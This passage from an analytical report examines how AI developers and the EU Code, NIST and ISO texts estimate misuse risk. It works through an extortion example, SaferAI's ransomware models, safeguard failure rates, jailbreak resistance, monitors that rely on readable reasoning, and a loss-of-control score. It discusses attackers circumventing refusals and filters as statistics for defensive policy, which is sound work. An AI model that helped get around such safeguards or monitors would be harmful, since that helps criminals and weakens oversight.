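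Three independent errors are unlikely to all be that large in the same direction. If halving and doubling are equally likely for each input and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends to a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, in each direction, which gives roughly €9 million to €100 million. But if the errors tend to go the same way, perhaps because the same optimistic expert supplied all three inputs, the range widens towards the factor of eight. Analysts combine messier ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, repeats this many thousands of times and records the spread of the results.

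A provider can add the expected losses from separate scenarios, as long as no loss appears under two of them. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires providers to decide whether each individual systemic risk from a model is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Because verbal scores can't be added, a provider with four risks rated "moderate" can't work out whether the total is moderate, critical or something else.

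### Scores and trials from developers

None of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated attaches probability or severity scores to a risk model. NVIDIA's framework comes closest to a formula, defining risk as likelihood times severity times observability. This resembles failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established engineering method in which a team scores each possible failure for how often it occurs, how bad it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores.

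Including observability has some merit, since a harm that nobody notices can continue for longer. For the formula to work, harms that are harder to observe must get higher scores. Observability also overlaps with the other two factors. If companies are slow to notice a break-in, the analysts' estimate should already include a higher chance of success and a larger loss, so a third factor would count the same weakness again.

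Such formulas have a bigger problem when analysts multiply scores instead of quantities. Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5. A common, minor harm scored 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity gets the same product as a rare catastrophe scored 1 and 5. If each step on the severity scale stands for a loss ten times larger, the catastrophe is 10,000 times worse per event, but its severity score is only five times higher. The product has no unit, so analysts cannot add it to another score or compare it with a limit in euros. Such scores can help a team decide what to look at first.

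Risk documents for individual models can contain more evidence than frameworks do. In November 2026, the developer of a model called Beam reported a trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The trial tested whether Beam gave more help than Kimi K3, another company's model, as one input to a judgement about the "marginal risk" of release (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A specialist scored each final plan against a rubric. The developer warned that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and concluded only that neither model offers "material" uplift to novices.

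The conclusion is in words rather than numbers, and a trial with 20 people could produce a result near zero even if the real effect were sizeable. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but measuring how much either helps requires a group that works without a model. The developer reasonably treated the trial as one piece of evidence rather than a measure of real-world capability. A risk estimate would also require the number of people who might try to cause harm, their chance of success with and without the model, and the scale of the harm. We can't tell from a single report how many developers have made such an estimate in 2026.

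### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires a provider that defines risk tiers to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The provider may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or work with other providers. It must justify the estimate and include its assumptions and uncertainties.

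This is closer to a supporting requirement than anything in Measure 3.4, because reviewers can later check the forecast against what happened. If a provider says there is a 70% chance that it will pass a tier within a year, a reviewer can check a year later whether it did. One forecast proves little either way, but over many forecasts, events given a 70% chance should happen about seven times in ten. Reviewers can't check estimates of rare disasters this way.

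The forecast is about capability, not harm, but analysts could use it to estimate losses. Suppose there is a 60% chance that by the start of next year the developer releases a model that raises the extortion success rate from 5% to 9%. The higher rate would cost a further €40 million a year (200 × 0.04 × €5 million), so the expected increase for next year is 60% of that, or €24 million. The Code doesn't require providers to use forecasts this way.

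The Code's signatories discussed forecasting in March 2026, at the third meeting of a taskforce that the European Commission runs for them. According to CADE's short summary, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view that they could update regularly and use in risk assessments. Research organisations presented possible approaches, and participants expected to refine the methods further.

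Pooling forecasts across providers would make them easier to check, since a single provider has too few tiers and models to build up a track record. But each provider defines its own tiers. If one provider's second tier means help for novices and another's means help for experts, the average of their forecast dates has no clear meaning. Providers would first have to agree on at least one common definition per risk. Each provider also tests its own models, so it influences both the forecast and the finding that a model has reached the tier.

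CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July, dealt with what providers can learn from models already in use. Measure 3.5 requires providers to use their best efforts to gather such information for the forecasts by monitoring models after release.

### SaferAI's numerical models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, is the most complete published attempt to apply the extortion example's approach to real attacks rather than invented ones. It presents nine risk models, ranging from invoice redirection by an amateur to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.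 The paper breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Their model of ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees is so similar to the extortion example that its baseline, which leaves out AI, is worth working through.

**Attackers.** The researchers assume that 700 "affiliates" worldwide use ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these are groups of roughly ten people. They narrow the 200 groups to the 40% that attack companies of this size, then to the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

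By one estimate, a group has enough staff time for about 150 attempts a year, while historical data suggest about 350. The final estimate is 200, with a range of 75 to 500. This is higher than the 150 that staff time allows, so at least one of those two figures must be wrong.

**Success.** The chances of completing the separate steps multiply to 6.4%.

They estimate that a successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage. Ransom accounts for $165,000 of this on average, because 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, and recovery costs another $650,000.

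The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers scale up the implied ransom income to all ransomware criminals and get about $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is a useful test of the attack numbers, although it assumes all the criminals earn about the same. It doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

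The researchers list their sources and the conflicts between them, so a reviewer can easily challenge every number in this chain. For example, one survey suggests that more than half of victims pay, not 30%. Documenting estimates this thoroughly is probably the part of the work most worth copying into a standard.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score. For the ransomware risk model, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For the other eight risk models, they used a language model to simulate experts. They then fitted a probability curve to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run drew all the factors from a single expert, to keep that expert's consistently high or low estimates together. The chance of each step depends on the success of the previous step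 and on the benchmark score, which captures some of the dependence between steps.

For ransomware attacks on these smaller companies, 100,000 simulation runs with the simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that completes every benchmark task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

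The range in the top row spans a factor of about 200. The most likely value, $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is well above its peak. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference. A standard would have to specify which central figure analysts report and forbid comparisons between different kinds.

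Murray and colleagues compared the average risk with current AI to the average baseline risk and found that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-level states, it appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts said these tools would hinder such attackers, but the researchers attribute part of the drop to the arithmetic, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

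Narrowing the range of an estimate can change its average even when the best guess stays the same. The researchers calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With values of 1, 10 and 40 attackers, the average is 13.5. If an estimator narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls by about a quarter, to 10, although nobody thinks there are fewer attackers.

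The human experts expected much larger effects than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities, with the simulated answers within 6% of the human ones on average. They disagreed on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, several low estimates produce a very low result. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

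None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine models. This matters for the extortion scenario because its analysts left out any change in the number of attempts. In the SaferAI method, Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider whether AI lets existing criminals make more attempts and whether it attracts less skilled criminals. If attempts also rose from 200 to 300, the yearly loss with the model would be €75 million instead of €50 million, and the model would account for €55 million of it. The loss would grow by a factor of 3.75, which is the 1.5-fold rise in attempts multiplied by the 2.5-fold rise in the success rate. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, attempts account for 31% of the growth. Murray and colleagues divide up the increases in their own models the same way.

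The researchers list many limits of their models, which assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards and leave out defenders' own adoption of AI. The curves describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so they don't give the chance of an exceptionally bad year, which the researchers think decision-makers might prefer to know. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

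### Numerical work in 2026

In a newer publication, Jackson and colleagues compare the SaferAI method with a proposal for estimating the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set threshold. The proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. SaferAI's models have the same mathematical form, but each follows one attack from start to finish, while the proposal covers the wider system, including the strength of defences.

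A Bayesian network can represent steps that depend on one another, which simple multiplication can't, but it needs many more judgements. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Most current models need fewer judgements because they treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

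Biological risk is harder to quantify than cyber risk because experts have no equivalent of breach reports and vulnerability databases to consult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes combining experts' estimates for each stage of an attack through the same kind of multiplication and simulation. The experts would have to reason almost entirely about attacks that have never happened, so the result would depend much more on which experts are chosen than it does for cyber risk.

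*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Two experts who gave the same probability of a million deaths may have imagined different ways it could happen, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a risk model.

Some risk scores can't be used as probabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for several factors into one measure of how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The score correlated at 0.57 with failures in contained simulations, which suggests that it carries some information about risk. But a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause harm, and an analyst couldn't multiply the score by a loss in euros to get an expected loss. To turn the score into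 a probability, researchers would need to know how often models with a given score fail in real use.

### The objection of false precision

Many people who work on AI risk distrust these calculations, with some reason. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted whether detailed models are worth building on such poor data. More detail requires more assumptions, and a small change in a poorly supported assumption can change the result greatly. The resulting figure can then create "a false sense of accuracy". As with reactor accidents, nobody can check the figure by observation without waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent.

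Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody writes it down. An analyst who reports "moderate" has also made a judgement about attempts, success rates and losses, but readers can't see it. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the extortion example, an expert may accept every figure except the 5%, and can then discuss it with the analyst and perhaps design a test for it. Two experts who both say "moderate" may never discover that one means €10 million and the other €70 million.

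This reply is a good argument against using words instead, but it doesn't justify giving a single figure without a range. The extortion analysts have no grounds for writing "€31.4 million", and even "€30 million" is misleading on its own. Jackson and colleagues recommend order-of-magnitude estimates where data are poor, along with sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. They also favour several simple models over one elaborate model, as in climate science. Analysts can be more confident when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and when the answers differ, they know which assumption to study.

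A harder version of the objection is that an honest range may be too wide to use, but that depends on the decision. If the largest acceptable loss were $5 million a year, a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion would be enough to show that the risk is too high. It would not be enough if the limit were $100 million, which falls inside the range. Wide ranges can also be enough for choosing between options, because two models may give different estimates of the total loss and still both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another.

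Numbers can make risk look smaller than it is, as well as more certain, which is the objection's usual concern. An analysis covers only the scenarios somebody chose to model, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound is good evidence that a risk is too high but poor evidence that it is low enough. In the extortion example, a developer could not rely on the €30 million figure to show that its model was safe, however carefully it had calculated the range, because the figure leaves out every other crime the model might assist.

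A standard could address much of this by requiring risk assessments to give a range with every central estimate, use no more digits than the range supports, list the inputs that most affect the result, and state which scenarios the total excludes. These requirements would not make the inputs true, but they would let readers judge how far to trust them, which readers cannot do from a number or an adjective alone.

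### Verdicts on estimates

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both a probability and a severity | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present |
| Units | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Time period | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exposed population | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Baseline without the model | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
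| Uncertainty carried through the calculation | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Addition across scenarios | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| **Overall** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

SaferAI is rated "present" because one of its criteria calls for developers to publish a probability and a severity for each scenario. The criterion doesn't require numbers, and Cohere scored 75% on it with verbal ratings. SaferAI's rating for units is based on its risk tolerance criteria, which suggest measuring cyberattacks by economic damage and chemical and biological risks by deaths.

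Several of the Code's "partial" ratings rest on passages outside Measure 3.4. Providers have to consider how many malicious actors there are, which covers the attackers but not the companies they might attack. They may review past incidents, which could supply a baseline, but no measure requires them to subtract it. They have to allow for uncertainty in the safety margin they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they don't have to show how that uncertainty affects the estimate. The forecasts of risk tiers would count as "present" because providers have to give a dated estimate with reasons, but these forecasts concern a model's future capabilities, not the harm it may do.

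## Counting the effect of safeguards

In the extortion example, the €30 million a year that the AI model adds is for a model without safeguards. A developer would normally filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor it for misuse, and train it to refuse criminal requests. The risk that remains after these measures is called the residual risk, and it is usually the figure that matters for a release decision.

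Safeguards are also the easiest place to make an estimate look better than it is. An analyst who writes "90% effective" instead of "60% effective" cuts the remaining loss to a quarter without changing any other input. A quantitative standard should therefore limit how much credit an analyst can take for a safeguard. It should require a measured failure rate, and it should not let the analyst assume that two safeguards fail independently, since the two diesel generators did not.

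### From €30 million to €9.6 million

Suppose refusal training blocks the model's help in 60% of the attempts where a criminal group would have used it. In those attempts, the group's chance of success returns to 2%. The added loss falls from €30 million to €12 million a year.

The developer then adds a filter that checks the model's answers. If the filter stops half of what the refusals miss, €6 million remains. But if whatever defeats the refusals usually defeats the filter too, the filter might stop only 20%, which leaves €9.6 million.

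| Safeguards counted | Assisted use that gets through | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | €30 million |
| Refusal training | 40% | €12 million |
| Refusal training and a filter that stops half of the rest | 20% | €6 million |
| Refusal training and a filter that stops a fifth of the rest | 32% | €9.6 million |

These percentages apply only to the loss that the model adds. Criminals would take €20 million a year without the model, and a safeguard on the model can't prevent that. An analyst who took 60% off the full €50 million would get €20 million, the same as the baseline, and would wrongly conclude that one mediocre safeguard had cancelled the model's whole effect.

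### Safeguards that fail together

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show whether the filter stops half of the remainder or a fifth of it. Suppose the developer runs 200 test attempts and records what each safeguard would have done by itself:

| | Filter stops it | Filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training stops it | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| Refusal training misses it | 16 | 64 | 80 |
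| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Of 200 attempts, refusal training stops 60% and the filter stops 50%. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates would expect 40 attempts to get past both (200 × 0.4 × 0.5), but 64 do (32%). One possible reason is that the developer built both safeguards from the same examples of misuse, so they share the same gaps.

The two separate rates show only that the share getting past both safeguards is between 0%, if the filter catches everything the refusals miss, and 40%, if it catches none of it. In money, that is between €0 and €12 million a year. A standard could let the analyst count only the better safeguard until somebody has tested the two together. This penalizes a developer whose safeguards catch different things, but that developer can get the extra credit by running the joint test.

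None of the four sources contains a rule like this. The SaferAI criteria come closest, with one checklist describing a threshold that "mitigations altogether must satisfy". A developer that measures its safeguards as a set doesn't need to know how their failures are linked, because the 32% already reflects the link. However, the checklist that Stelling and colleagues use doesn't require a joint measurement, so a developer could still multiply separate rates to show that it met the threshold.

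Theft can defeat several safeguards at once, since a developer can't filter or monitor a copy of the model that it doesn't control. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the criminal groups have an unprotected copy for the whole year. The expected added loss rises only slightly, from €9.6 million to about €10 million (0.98 × 9.6 + 0.02 × 30). But if the safeguards let through only 1% of assisted use, the same 2% chance of theft would account for two-thirds of the remaining loss. Past a certain point, a better filter hardly lowers the estimate, and the analyst should look at security instead.

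### What a safeguard test can measure

If refusal training stops 120 of 200 test attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 53% to 67%. The added loss with this safeguard alone is therefore between €10 million and €14 million. If both safeguards together fail in 64 of 200 attempts, the range for their failure rate is about 26% to 38%, which gives an added loss of €7.7 million to €11.5 million. Halving the width of these ranges would take about four times as many tests.

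The filter's 20% is uncertain, with a range of about 11% to 29%, because only the 80 attempts that got past the refusals tested the filter. As refusals improve, fewer attempts reach the filter, so a developer with one very good safeguard needs many attempts to measure the next one.

Sampling error is manageable. A bigger difficulty is that developers can easily test single requests, but the risk model requires a rate per extortion attempt, which may involve many requests. Suppose each attempt involves five requests, and a safeguard stops each one independently with 60% probability. The safeguard then stops about 8% of attempts (0.6^5) if the group needs only one answer, and about 99% (1 − 0.4^5) if it needs all five. An analyst who enters the per-request 60% as the per-attempt rate could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the safeguard's effect.

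The developer also has to test the version that customers get. A developer can make most filters stricter or looser, and a stricter setting blocks more legitimate work as well as more crime. If the developer tests a strict setting and then releases a looser one, the measured rate doesn't apply to the released product.

### Risk with and without safeguards in the Code

Appendix 3.3 of the Code is the most specific official text on testing safeguards. Providers have to assess their effectiveness "under adversarial pressure", meaning while somebody is trying to defeat them. They must use state-of-the-art techniques and take account of:

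- how far the safeguards work as planned;
- how far people have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them;
- the probability that their effectiveness will change in future.

The depth of testing depends on how much the decision to accept the risk relies on the safeguard. This rule is sensible and similar to how the NRC ties the grade of a nuclear analysis to its use. A developer that would accept €40 million of added loss could release the extortion model without safeguards, so it would have little to prove about them. A developer with a limit of €10 million would need the filter, because refusal training alone leaves €12 million of added loss.

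The appendix sets no failure rate, number of tests or unit. Measure 5.1 requires providers to implement safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" but lets them decide what level is sufficient. It lists "quantitative safety guarantees" as one of eight examples of safeguards, all optional.

Measure 7.3 comes closer to a residual risk calculation. Before release, a provider must send the AI Office a report that compares the systemic risks with safeguards in place to those "with the model fully elicited". In the extortion example, the report would compare €9.6 million to €30 million. The provider must also describe each safety measure and its limitations.

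The European Commission's text still lets providers make this comparison in words. A provider could write "critical without safeguards, moderate with them", and nobody could work out from that how much the safeguards contribute. The measure also doesn't specify whether the provider has to test its safeguards together or may multiply their separate rates, and the result is either €9.6 million or €6 million depending on the method.

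The third gap concerns elicitation, or how hard testers try to get the most out of a model. Suppose a model without safeguards adds €30 million of risk when criminals get the most out of it and €20 million when they use it in an ordinary way. A provider tests its safeguards only against ordinary use and finds €8 million of risk. Compared with €30 million, the safeguards seem to remove 73% of the risk, but the test shows only a 60% reduction under ordinary use, and nobody has tested the safeguards against criminals who get the most out of the model. A standard should require the same elicitation effort when measuring risk with and without safeguards.

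### Controls and residual risk in ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST texts

ISO/IEC 23894 calls safeguards "controls" and covers them under risk identification, so an organisation lists its existing controls before it analyses the risk. This order is right, because estimating residual risk requires knowing which safeguards are in place. Later clauses cover choosing and planning further treatments, then monitoring and review. None of the headings is about measuring how often a control fails.

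Under MANAGE 1.4 of NIST's general framework, on which the Profile builds, organisations document residual risk for users and for companies that acquire the system. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. Read literally, this definition would miss most of the risk that remains in the extortion example. The developer has partly mitigated the extortion risk, and the €9.6 million is the part that its safeguards fail to stop.

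MEASURE 2.6 is more useful. It calls for evidence that a system's residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The Profile's actions under it include verifying that a system properly handles malicious requests, including requests for help with extortion and cyberattacks, and regularly evaluating whether people can circumvent the system's safety measures. An organisation that did both would have much of the data it needs to estimate a failure rate, but NIST doesn't require that estimate or explain how to subtract the effect of a safeguard from a risk.

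A safeguard, such as a filter, may also come from another company. GOVERN 6.2, which NIST quotes in a table comparing its framework with ISO/IEC 42001, calls for contingency processes to handle failures in high-risk third-party systems. Those processes could help the developer respond when a supplier's filter failed, but they wouldn't tell an analyst how often to expect failures.

### Key control indicators and their scores

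Of the four, only SaferAI's criteria call for developers to set a numerical threshold in advance for each key control indicator. SaferAI's examples are a refusal rate above 99%, or a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

They apply this to three kinds of safeguard: deployment measures against misuse, containment measures against theft, and assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model won't cause harm through its own actions. The table gives the results for the twelve frameworks.

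| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Developers scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for misuse safeguards, in words | 75% (OpenAI) | 0 |
| Thresholds for misuse safeguards, in numbers | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 |
| Thresholds for security against theft, in words | 90% (G42) | 0 |
| Thresholds for security against theft, in numbers | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 |
| Thresholds for assurance processes | 50% (OpenAI) | 8 |
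| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% (six developers) | 3 |
| Proof that security measures meet their thresholds | 50% (Amazon) | 4 |
| Reasons why the thresholds keep risk within tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 1 |

No developer scores above 10% on numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards, the thresholds that the extortion analysts need. Weak incentives can't explain much of these low scores, but the rating gives companies little reason to improve because the criterion makes up less than 1% of their overall score.

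The thresholds stated in words are hard to convert into numbers. In the version of its policy that SaferAI rated, Anthropic aimed for safeguards that make it "highly unlikely" that realistic attackers can "consistently" obtain dangerous help. Two analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten on what that permits. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but doesn't define "moderate".

OpenAI scores best because it separates three aims: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. This would help an analyst, since each aim needs its own measurement. For example, a refusal prevents harm immediately, but detection helps only if somebody acts before the targeted company loses money. Detecting 90% of harmful use might prevent very little extortion if the response takes a month.

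Google DeepMind gets 50% for security thresholds because it uses security levels published by the research organisation RAND. These levels are much more definite than "appropriate security", but they aren't probabilities, so the analyst would still have to estimate the chance of theft at a given level to get a figure like the 2% above.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that no developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient to meet its thresholds. Six score 25% for having some process that could produce evidence. Amazon and Microsoft commit to retesting their models with the safeguards in place, which is the right experiment. Anthropic and Meta commit to stress-testing, though Meta does so only for models it isn't considering for external release. OpenAI lists possible safeguard tests without committing to run them. Amazon scores 50% for security because it uses formal methods, mathematical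 checks that a system behaves as specified, on some of its measures.

The raters require strong evidence for full marks. In their example, a developer would show by experiment that a certain amount of refusal training achieves 99.9% resistance to jailbreaks. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. The checklist doesn't mention sample sizes, but it requires the developer to decide what will count as sufficient before it sees the results. Any standard should include this rule, because a developer that has worked on a safeguard for months will be tempted to find its test results good enough.

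### Which measurements developers publish

A developer that does not commit to a threshold may still have measured its safeguards and reported the results in a model card or an internal report. OpenAI's staff compile information on planned safeguards into a Safeguards Report for an internal advisory group. Anthropic's staff send an equivalent report to the chief executive, who shares the resulting decisions with the board.

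Developers vary in how much of their safeguard testing they make public. Under SaferAI's criterion on sharing test results, developers should publish every assessment of their safeguards. Anthropic scores 90% on it, partly for promising public summaries, OpenAI and Microsoft score 75%, and Magic and Naver score 0%. A developer can meet most of the criterion with summaries that don't include a failure rate.

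The Code gives the AI Office much more than the public. Providers publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries contain "high-level descriptions" of safeguards, and providers may remove anything that would make the safeguards less effective. Nobody should want a developer to publish the 64 attempts that got past both safeguards. But the number 64 is of little use to a criminal, and an outside analyst can do almost nothing without it. A standard could require a short public record of this kind:

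| Item | Entry in the extortion example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One complete extortion attempt |
| Safeguards tested | Refusal training and filter, at the settings used for customers |
| Attempts tested | 200 |
| Missed by refusal training | 80 |
| Missed by the filter | 100 |
| Missed by both | 64 (32%; 95% range 26% to 38%) |
| Date of test and model version | Before release, release version |
| Retest due | Six months after release |

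### How long a measured rate lasts

The last row is there because attackers learn to get around safeguards. If refusal training stops 60% of assisted use on the day of release and this share falls steadily to 30% after a year, the average over the year is 45%. The added loss with this safeguard alone is then €16.5 million instead of €12 million, even though the original test was accurate.

All four sources recognise that safeguards or the conditions around them can change. ISO/IEC 23894 has a principle that risk management should be dynamic, partly because AI systems can change through continuous learning. The Code goes further by covering the chance of future change in Appendix 3.3. Under Measure 1.3, a material loss of safeguard effectiveness is a reason for a provider to reassess its whole framework. Providers must also tell the AI Office about developments that affect how well safeguards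 work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read, which would weaken any monitor that relies on it.

Serious incident reports under the Code must list any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Over several years, these reports could show which safeguards tend to fail together. But they can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the attempts that the safeguards stopped.

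SaferAI's raters check whether developers monitor their safeguards continuously and justify, with confidence levels, the claim that they would notice if a safeguard fell below its threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta share the top score of 50%. Anthropic promised to review its safeguards for ASL-3, a stricter tier for more dangerous models, "on a reasonable cadence", but didn't set a date.

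No source specifies how fast an analyst should assume that a safeguard loses effectiveness, and there may not yet be enough data to choose a rate. An expiry date would be easier to write into a standard. For example, after six months the developer would have to repeat the test or stop counting the safeguard. If the developer stopped counting it, the extortion estimate would return to €30 million, which should be enough reason to repeat the test.

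### Verdicts on safeguards

| Demand | ISO/IEC 23894 | The Profile | The Code | SaferAI criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the safeguards counted | Partial | Partial | Present | Present |
| A measured failure rate per attempt | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A numerical threshold set in advance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Risk with and without safeguards | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial |
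| A rule for joint failure | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A rule for decline over time | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| **Overall** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Rating the Code "present" for estimating risk with and without safeguards is generous. A reviewer can check that a provider's report contains both estimates, but the report would pass even if each were only an adjective such as "high" or "low". ISO/IEC 23894 only just qualifies as "partial", because an organisation could follow its headings on controls and review without ever testing a safeguard.

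## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

After safeguards, the extortion model adds an estimated €6 million a year if the refusals and the filter fail independently, or €9.6 million if they fail together as often as in the joint test. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs a risk tolerance to compare the estimate with, which somebody has to choose.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

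Most developers set their limits by what a model can do rather than by how much harm it may cause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. In the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, for example, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches such a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

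Risk can change while a model's capability stays the same. Losses rise if criminal groups use the model in more hacking attempts, and fall if the developer adds a filter. A model can therefore be below a capability threshold and still cause more harm than the developer would tolerate.

Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds, because a developer can test a model's capabilities before release but can only estimate how many criminals will use it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

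In the extortion example, suppose the developer will tolerate an added loss of €10 million a year. Each percentage point that the model adds to the criminals' success rate costs €10 million (200 × 0.01 × €5 million). Without safeguards, the rate may therefore rise from 2% to at most 3%. With safeguards that let through 32% of assisted use, it may rise to about 5.1%. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to that success rate. To find it, the analysts need a way to convert test scores to probabilities, which all four sources lack.

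Without that step, a threshold can be precise and still have no known connection to harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, includes a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two testers could agree on whether a model had reached the tier, but the tier doesn't show how much extortion such a model would add, or why the threshold is eight hours rather than four. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers.

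### What ISO and NIST leave to the organisation

Clause 6.3.4 of ISO/IEC 23894, on risk criteria, extends the clause with the same number in ISO 31000. In the ISO 31000 clause, ISO (2018) advises an organisation to specify the amount and type of risk it may or may not take, relative to its objectives, and to consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders. The clause contains no figure for acceptable risk and no method for choosing one.

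The list also includes the organisation's capacity. This is relevant to risks to the organisation itself, since a large company can survive a loss that would ruin a small one. But it makes little sense to consider capacity for extortion, because other companies bear the loss and the developer's wealth gives them no reason to accept more of it.

ISO also describes risk criteria as dynamic and advises organisations to amend them when necessary. The clause doesn't prevent a developer from raising its limit to €12 million after seeing an estimate of €9.6 million. If no treatment reduces a risk enough, ISO advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. It lists abandoning the activity as an option but doesn't require it.

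A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, is stricter about procedure. It requires providers of AI systems to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels either.

NIST states that its general framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. Under MAP 1.5, organisations determine and document their own tolerance, and under GOVERN 1.3 they use it to decide how much risk management they need. But if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the framework says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

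The Profile's actions under GOVERN 1.3 list factors for defining risk tiers, such as harm to public safety and the possibility of malicious use. They also suggest minimum thresholds for performance or assurance as part of a "go/no-go" decision on deployment, and a plan for halting a system whose risk is unacceptable. The developer in the extortion example could follow the suggestion about thresholds by adopting a rule such as "release only if refusal training stops at least 60% of test attempts". The model would pass even though the developer had never decided how much extortion was acceptable.

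### Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code

The Code goes furthest of the official texts. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers must be defined in terms of capabilities and may also include risk estimates or other metrics. The provider can use a different kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must consider.

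The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify how this approach "ensures" that they are. A provider that used METR's eight-hour tier would have to argue that a model below it poses an acceptable risk. A number would belong in that argument, but the measure doesn't require one, and the European Commission's text defines "acceptable" only by the provider's own criteria. One provider could set its limit at €10 million a year and another at €10 billion, and each could show that its tiers kept risk below its limit.

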